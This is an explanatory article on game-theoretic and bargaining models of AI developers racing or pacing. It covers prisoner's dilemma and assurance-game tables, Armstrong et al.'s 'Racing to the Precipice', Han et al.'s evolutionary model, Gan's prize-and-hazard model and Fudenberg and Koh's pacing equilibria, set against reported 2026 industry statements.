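# Can game theory and bargaining theory explain how AI developers coordinate?

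## The question and the basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The related field of bargaining theory studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement and why they sometimes fail to reach one. For about a decade, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have applied ideas from both fields to frontier developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability so far. These companies may all want the industry to move more carefully while each fears being the only one to do so.

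By late 2026 the companies described their own position this way. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his call. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

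Between those two dates the companies kept releasing models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counted twelve models from those three and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. Figures from outside the vendors also showed improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark and judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement.

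AI companies and their employees already explain their behavior partly by what their competitors might do. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Both claims describe a game, so we can write it down and check what follows from it.

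### Who the players are, and what they might coordinate

The main players are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them, and the US and Chinese governments can change the rules for everyone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Most game-theoretic models simplify by treating each company as a single decision-maker, although people within a company can take their own positions, as OpenAI's chief scientist did by signing the employees' statement.

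"Coordination" covers several acts. The mildest is sharing safety information. OpenAI did something similar when it decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals can learn from the figures. Common standards go further, because every developer would have to pass the same test before moving to a stronger model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described one such proposal, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler also noted that no formal agreement to slow down existed as of August.

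Pacing means limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a defined kind of development. People who agree on the danger disagree about which they want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international deal.

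The choice of definition affects the puzzle. A company that paces still releases stronger models, only later than it could have, so many releases in one November do not prove that anyone was racing, that is, developing as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work. Settling the question requires knowing when each model would have appeared without restraint, which outsiders rarely know. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by six weeks, since nobody outside the company ever saw the original date.

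The stakes also depend on the action. A company gives up little by sharing a safety finding on its own, but it may lose its place at the frontier if it pauses alone. The rest of this section covers the choice between pacing and racing, where the conflict is sharp enough to need a theory.

### One table, two games

A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and it can reflect fear of a disaster as well as hope of profit.

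Take two companies, A and B, that must each choose without knowing the other's choice. In every cell A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

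Trusting B does not give A a reason to pace. Suppose A believes that B will pace with probability *p*. Pacing is then worth 3*p* to A, while racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth exactly 1 more than pacing, whatever the value of *p*.

In another version of the game, a company racing alone may cause a disaster that would strike it too. If the chance of disaster is one half, and a disaster wipes out everything the company hoped to gain, then its prize of 4 is worth only 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

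| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better to pace if B paces, getting 3 rather than 2, but still does better to race if B races, getting 1 rather than 0. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt the others will help.

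If a lone racer's payoff is *t* and A believes B will pace with probability *p*, A should pace when 3*p* is greater than *tp* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *t*). With *t* at 2, A must think it more likely than not that B will pace. At 2.5, the required probability rises to two thirds. At 3, pacing only ties with racing even if A is certain that B will pace, and above 3, A should race whatever it expects B to do. A modest error about the size of the danger can therefore move the companies from one game to the other.

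Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related argument, mainly about states that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field). They first use the same payoffs as the first table here and warn that only the order of the numbers matters. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring lasting dominance over the losers, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, but a player whose rival refrains now gets 3 either way, so any doubt that the rival will refrain makes racing the better choice again. Their case depends more on a further claim, that a player who refrains from racing makes its opponent less likely to race.

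People often say "prisoner's dilemma" when what they describe could be either game. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true in the second table. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that its rivals would not. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Taken at face value, that is the preference of a player in an assurance game. But a company that means to race would also have reason to say this, because it gains if it persuades its rival to pace: 4 instead of 1 in the first table, and 2 instead of 1 in the second.

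### The collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a race to the bottom on safety. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and studying its systems' effects. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, so they cut their spending too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

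Askell and her co-authors call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. An older definition required that defecting be in each party's interest regardless of what others do. Theirs requires only that it be in each company's interest given what that company *expects* others to do, so the term covers an assurance game with too little trust as well as a prisoner's dilemma. They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which companies can do while competing over everything else.

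They name five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a quantity in the tables above. High trust means a large *p*. Shared upside raises the payoff of 3 that each developer gets when both pace, and shared downside lowers the 1 that each gets when both race. Low exposure raises the 0 that a developer gets from pacing alone. Low advantage reduces what a developer gains from racing alone, which is the change made between the first table and the second.

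Outside institutions can change these numbers. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies bear more of the cost of failure. AI companies face the same pressures, but more weakly, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

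The analysis depends on there being at least a moderate advantage in coming first. The paper acknowledges that there may be none, since latecomers in many industries learn from the leader's research and overtake the leader. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, but as a worst case rather than an accurate description, and it notes that treating companies this way can help to make them so.

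### Repetition and commitment

Companies choose between pacing and racing with each new model, so they are playing a repeated game, one in which the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. Suppose they repeat the game in the first table, and *d* is the chance after each round that another follows. Their rule is to pace until one of them races, and then both race for good. A company that keeps to this rule expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that breaks it gets 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the rule gives a higher expected total whenever *d* is above one third.

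So repetition can sustain pacing even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't guarantee it, because permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Askell and colleagues note that the repeated game resembles a stag hunt, where the players could likewise settle into either of two equilibria, and they regard repeated problems as generally easier to solve than single encounters. But the calculation assumes that each company sees what the other did before choosing again, and that future gains are worth waiting for. Askell and colleagues observe that if AI progress became very rapid, the situation would look more like a single round, and the threat of later retaliation would deter less.

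A commitment changes the payoffs directly. Suppose each company gives a neutral party a bond worth 2, which it forfeits if it races while the other paces. The lone racer's payoff then drops from 4 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game even without a disaster. This works only if someone can detect the racing and keep the bond.

Most promises by AI developers have had no such backing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise addresses a real fear of losing to a careless rival. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough, and it faced no penalty for judging in its own favor.

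### Three things "explain" may mean

A model can explain an outcome by showing how it is possible. With only four payoffs, the first table does this for the puzzle of 2026, showing that companies can sincerely prefer a slower pace and still all race without any of them making a mistake. Askell and colleagues claim little more than this for their own analysis, saying that they study pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions".

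Showing why something actually happened is harder, because it requires evidence that the companies had the payoffs and beliefs in the model and acted on them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and none did. Felstead explains this by saying that no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei gives a different reason for thinking a slowdown made little sense at the time: the models were too weak for developers to learn much from studying them. In the model's terms, Felstead's account is that mutual restraint was worth having but *p* was too low, while Amodei's implies that the payoff of 3 for mutual restraint was too high, so even perfect trust would have changed little. The refusal is consistent with both accounts, and deciding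 between them requires evidence from outside the table.

The two games also differ in what they predict. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, predicts that everyone races. The assurance game allows two outcomes, so predicting which one will occur requires a separate theory of what the companies expect. Observing a race does not show which game the companies are playing, because racing is an equilibrium in both. A company holding back alone would be more informative, and OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". A modeller can always say afterwards that the payoffs must have been different, but the model then predicts nothing until someone measures the payoffs beforehand.

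There are four competing views. The first holds that competition explains haste, and its supporters have built formal models in which companies cut safety work to get ahead. The second holds that shared danger permits restraint, because racing is a poor bet when others hold back and a disaster would ruin the winner too. The third applies to companies a theory written for AI agents that can read each other's programs, and treats a developer's published rules as something like a program. The fourth holds that habit, politics, money or self-promotion explains how companies behave, and that the models do not explain it at all. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, includes a blunt example from David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and their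 smaller competitors cannot.

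## The view that competition makes developers hurry

The previous section's tables listed payoffs without explaining why racing alone should bring 4 when pacing together brings 3. Researchers who think that competition explains haste derive such payoffs from how far ahead a developer is, how much time it saves by cutting corners, and how much more the winner gets than the losers. Three of their models provide the strongest case for this view, and the details of each also show where it is open to doubt.

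### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the three, assumes that the first true AI will be extremely powerful and that several developers compete to build it. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

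A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the developer values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next developer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The leader can afford precautions up to the point where the follower is indifferent between the two:

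*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader took more care than this, the follower would win by taking less care than the leader. If the leader took less, it would run an extra risk without gaining anything.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. With enmity of 0.3, the same lead lets the leader be completely safe.

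At *e* = 0.5, the model has the same structure as the puzzle that opened this subject. If both developers took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 in the race. But the follower has reason to break an agreement on full safety, because it could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7, and winning would be worth nearly 0.7. At *e* = 1, the follower gets 0 from the race and would also get 0 from a perfectly safe victory by the leader, so it has no reason to want restraint. The model therefore fits companies that all say they would prefer a slower pace only if their enmity is well below the maximum.

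The developers in this model race even though a disaster would harm everyone equally. Fear of disaster limits how far the follower undercuts, but it does not remove the pressure on the leader.

More developers usually raise the risk of disaster, because they shrink the lead. Suppose each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. The gap between the best two of *n* developers then averages μ/(*n* + 1). With μ and *e* both at 1, the overall risk of disaster is 67% for two developers and 83% for five. A larger μ makes capability count for more relative to corner-cutting, which lowers the risk.

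Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When each developer knows only its own capability, only the weak ones risk low safety, and a weak one is less likely to win when there are more developers. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, their formulas still give a higher risk with five developers (72%) than with two (56%). But if μ is 5, the risk is 3% with two and about 1% with five. Across the whole model, risk is lowest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, which complicates the case for transparency.

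Armstrong and colleagues think enmity is the quantity in their model that people can most readily change. They suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. A windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share extreme profits, would also reduce enmity. In the journal version, published in 2016, they are rightly cautious and recommend acting on the results only "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

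### How unsafe conduct spreads

Armstrong's model assumes that developers calculate perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) did not need this assumption in *To regulate or not*, because they used evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of simple players who copy whoever is doing well. The players here are simulated developers who meet in races lasting many rounds and choose in each round between two actions, SAFE and UNSAFE.

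SAFE costs *c* per round and moves a developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at speed *s*, which is greater than 1. (The letter *s* stood for safety above and stands for speed from here on.) In each round the two developers also divide a fixed market income, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. The original model includes a chance that someone detects unsafe work, which then earns nothing in that round. A simpler version, from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, leaves detection out. Here are its payoffs to the row player, with the values for *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5:

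| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In a single round, UNSAFE is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because the market is the same size and neither pays for precautions, so there is no dilemma. The only reason to choose safety is the chance of a setback. A developer that is always unsafe has probability *q* of losing everything it has gained, and one that is unsafe half the time has probability *q*/2.

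The developer that first completes *W* rounds of work also wins a final prize, *B*. In the main example, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100, so the prize averages 100 per round, compared with a market income of 4. With numbers like these, ignoring the income gives a good approximation.

Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds and split the prize. An unsafe one needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so it earns the prize at *s* times the rate. Against a safe rival it takes the whole prize, and against an unsafe rival it takes half. Allowing for the chance of a setback, and counting in units of *B*/2*W* (what each of two safe developers earns per round), the payoffs become:

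| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always UNSAFE** | 2*s*(1 − *q*) | *s*(1 − *q*) |

When 1 > *s*(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 1 − 1/*s*, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe.

To answer the separate question of whether safety spreads, Han and colleagues compared how easily one safe developer can convert an unsafe population with how easily one unsafe developer can convert a safe population. In a large population, this comparison reduces to which strategy does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Economists call that strategy risk-dominant. Adding up each row shows that safety is risk-dominant when 1 + 0 is greater than 2*s*(1 − *q*) + *s*(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

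If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two bounds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and developers as a group are better off for it. When the risk is above 0.78, safe work spreads. The range between the bounds is called the dilemma zone, where all developers would gain from safety but unsafe work spreads anyway. In the paper's simulations, unsafe developers dominated at a risk of 0.6 and safe ones at 0.9. Unsafe developers had a 50% chance of being detected in each round, but this made little difference because a detected developer lost only that round's income.

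The dilemma zone contains both games from the previous section. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer gets 1.2 against a safe rival, more than the 1 it would get by also being safe, but two unsafe developers get only 0.6 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, it becomes an assurance game. At a risk of 0.7, for example, an unsafe developer gets only 0.9 against a safe rival, so mutual safety is an equilibrium. Unsafe conduct still spreads at that risk, because a developer should be safe only if it is more than about 82% sure that its rival will be. Even developers who would willingly match a rival's restraint can therefore end up racing.

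Retaliation doesn't help them either. In the previous section's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players could sustain a rule of pacing until the other side races if another round was likely enough. Han and colleagues tested a similar rule, under which a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, and found that it did not make safe outcomes more common. One safe round against an unsafe rival leaves the developer permanently behind, and because the leader takes the whole prize, the developer gains nothing by matching the rival's speed afterwards.

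In this baseline model, only the unsafe developer suffers the setback. Its rival and the public lose nothing, so the model is closer to a product failure that ruins one company than to the catastrophe that AI developers warn about. Han and his co-authors checked whether this mattered by letting the safe rival lose some or all of its gains too. When the prize is large, the two bounds stay the same, but the reason is slightly artificial, since a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. They also define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out harm to everyone else. If that harm were included, safety would be preferable at much lower levels of risk, and the dilemma zone would extend further down.

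The results also depend on developers thinking that the prize is near. When Han and colleagues lengthened the race to a million rounds, yearly product sales outweighed the distant prize, and safe developers did well. In that case, they worried instead that developers would be too cautious when the risks were low.

Adding developers widens the dilemma zone. With *N* developers, the lower bound is still 1 − 1/*s*, but the upper bound becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The upper bound is 0.78 for two developers, as above, and 0.94 for five, which leaves very little room for safety to spread by itself. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

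This last result assumes that everyone competes with everyone else. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on unequal networks, where a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe conduct became much less common. That is some comfort for the AI industry as a whole, but probably less for its frontier, where a handful of companies sell similar models to the same customers. (Researchers have also run versions of the game as an experiment, including one with language models as the players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).)

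### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A developer may hurry because it wants to win, or because other people bear much of the danger it creates. The two motives are hard to separate in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) built a model to measure them individually.

The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, which adds to a stock of knowledge, and the rest serves customers. When research is faster, dangerous capabilities arrive before much safety knowledge has built up, which raises the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet. A disaster at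 any one developer destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

If one of three racing developers delays its arrival by another month, the delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because profits come later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. The delay also reduces the danger, but only by a third as much as if all three developers waited. If *V* is the reduction in total hazard when all three wait a month, a racing developer accepts the delay when *V*/3 is greater than 2.75%, so *V* must exceed about 8.3%. The reduction in danger also benefits its two rivals, but the developer doesn't take that into account.

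Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint profits. Under the common rule, all three arrive together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the full reduction in danger counts. Another month is then worthwhile whenever *V* exceeds 0.25%. In a third case, the developers still choose separately, but a lottery awards the prize regardless of who arrives first. Each developer then needs *V*/3 to exceed 0.25%, so *V* must exceed 0.75%.

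| | Racing | Separate choices, no contest | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction needed to accept another month | 8.3% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Share of computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

The paper's most striking figure, a factor of 33, is the ratio of the hurdles in the first row, 8.3% to 0.25%. Racing developers get through the period in roughly a quarter of the time that coordinated ones take, so the factor does not mean that they go 33 times as fast. The factor depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is. Gan gets a factor of 6.9 if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

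How much of the risk comes from the contest for the prize depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would save, or 91%. If each developer first counts all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest afterwards then saves the last 27 points, or 39% of the total. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if full speed carries a 25% risk.

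The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much benefit to accept a delay, which triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Neither force alone comes close to producing the full race, so quoting the 91% by itself as the share of the danger due to competition would be a mistake.

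Treating the first column of the table as a prediction would be a bigger mistake, because it rests on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is also assumed. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival until racing developers chose exactly that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if developers were racing, and how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule, but it cannot show that they are racing.

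Perhaps the best point in favour of the view is that a modest advantage from arriving first is enough to produce a dangerous race, provided that the prize is large and each developer ignores the danger to the others. In such a contest, a developer with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time from an equal start. By the same formula, a three-month lead, which is closer to the gaps that Amodei describes among American companies, raises its chance to about 39%.

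In Gan's model, if only one of the three developers cuts its research share to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If one developer slows down only slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is more than three times the value of the business each developer keeps, and speed up when it is less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that holding back makes an opponent less likely to race is therefore true in some versions of this model and false in others.

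### More racers, and racing for a prize nobody should want

In Gan's main calculation, two racing developers would take almost 28 months to get through the period, with a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three would take 18 months, with a 75% risk, and four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% risk. Adding a developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and every developer then bears a smaller fraction of the danger it creates.

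This result comes partly from the assumption that a fixed total hazard is divided among the developers, however many there are. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may choose to go slower as the number of developers grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, but he presents this as a numerical finding, not a general law.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value to each company of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but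 the companies still race towards it.

It can be rational for a company to race despite the risk of a catastrophe. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, a catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it had stayed in the market, so if others are racing, it may as well take its chance of winning. Dziuda and coauthors think this helps to explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep spending billions on it. A company in that position would sincerely welcome a rule that bound everyone.

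Giving every company more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical number. Below that number of competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because companies put some of them into safety, while above it they add to the danger. Restricting computing power could therefore help or hurt, depending on how many companies there are.

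*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument to its extreme, concluding that developers race however large the potential catastrophe is. In ordinary investment theory, a large chance of an irreversible loss is a reason to wait. In this paper, the catastrophe harms a developer equally whether it moved first or held back, so it doesn't affect which option the developer prefers. This conclusion assumes that one developer's restraint does nothing to prevent the disaster. In Gan's model restraint prevents some of it, so the size of the danger does affect the choice. Much of the disagreement about whether fear can slow the race is over whether a developer that holds back makes the world safer or only lets someone else build the same thing a little later.

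### Which assumptions carry the results

All of these models depend on the winner getting much more than the losers. In Armstrong's model this gap is called enmity, and a leader whose advantage exceeds it takes full precautions. The assumption is extreme in Han's large-prize case, where unsafe work that is only 1% faster than safe work wins the whole prize, even though it barely changes when the technology arrives. The dilemma zone then runs from a risk of 0.01 to 0.67, which is wider than when unsafe work is 50% faster. Gan's graded contest is more believable. Its outcome is sensitive to how much an early arrival counts, and halving that cuts the risk from 75% to 49%.

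It is uncertain whether frontier AI development works like this. Companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which fits Askell and colleagues' point about latecomers. If that continues, the prize for being first is small, and these models predict that companies will hurry much less. The opposing argument is that an AI able to speed up its own development could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Nobody has won the prize yet, so companies act on their expectations of it, and how much they hurry depends on which argument they believe.

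The models also fix how a developer can trade safety for speed. In Armstrong's model, a developer always gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety. In Han's original model, precautions bring a commercial benefit only when someone detects unsafe work, which can leave a safe rival with the whole market for that round. In the simpler version, they bring none. Stricter liability or more demanding customers would make skimping on safety less attractive, and Askell and colleagues credit such pressures with helping to keep drug companies careful. Gan first holds safety research at 5% of computing power, then tries higher shares. At 25%, racing developers put all the remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk is 4%.

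Gan's model also makes the less obvious assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time, which is why waiting is valuable. If knowledge did not accumulate, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for pacing therefore depends on safety research making good use of the extra time, however strong the competition.

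Finally, developers in these models have little chance to respond to one another. Armstrong's developers choose a safety level once. Gan's choose a research share and keep it for the whole period, even if a rival pulls ahead or a near-disaster changes everyone's mind. Han's can respond from round to round, but by then the prize is gone. Real companies revise their plans with every model and can see at least some of what their competitors release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms choose their speed again at every moment. A disaster in their model would end both firms' profits.

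## The view that shared danger lets rivals hold back

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals can restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies that idea to AI and examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Neither firm in the model considers harm to the public, so each would slow down only because a disaster would end its own income.

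### A safety threshold that keeps moving

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It advances at a constant speed *g*, greater than 0 but less than 1, so racing firms advance faster than it does. Pacing in this model means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

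The hazard depends only on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold, and generally rises the further the firm goes above it. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits at any moment are

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when both advance. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so the hazard is the only reason to slow down.

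In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared catastrophe does not affect any developer's decision. Here it does, because the leading firm controls the hazard. Both firms become safer when the leader slows down, but a slowdown by the follower makes neither safer.

### Racing, pacing, or either

The paper's main theorem concerns two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are already a little above it, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that has fallen behind races to close the gap, and the leader chooses the best time to stop and let it catch up. Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, which a real company may find harder to accept than slowing down.

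Since the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much as the real race. Comparing it with two cutoffs shows which patterns are equilibria:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
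| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

An equilibrium here has to hold from every possible starting position, with each firm looking only at the current capabilities and the threshold.

A firm that paces gives up a fraction 1 − *g* of its speed, which slows its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. If its rival paces too, the firm regains (1 − *g*)β of that growth because the rival takes less business from it. The lower cutoff is therefore the growth each firm loses when both pace, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm loses when it paces alone. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never does.

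Below the lower cutoff, two firms that are level at the threshold would both rather race. Above it, both would rather pace, and pacing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, their situation resembles the assurance game. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the model has no region where these firms both prefer pacing but cannot sustain it, because each can respond as soon as its rival speeds up, so neither gets the payoff of 4 for racing alone. This depends on each firm seeing its rival's progress without delay.

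### A worked example

One of the paper's examples falls in this middle region. With α at 2, β at 1, *r* at 3 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the example's effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them.

A stream of profits is worth 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate) for each unit of current profit, and the discount rate here is 3. If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 with no hazard, and each firm gets 1/2.5, or 0.40. If both race, profits grow at 1 with an effective hazard of 0.9, and each gets 1/2.9, or 0.345, so each firm gets 16% more when both pace than when both race.

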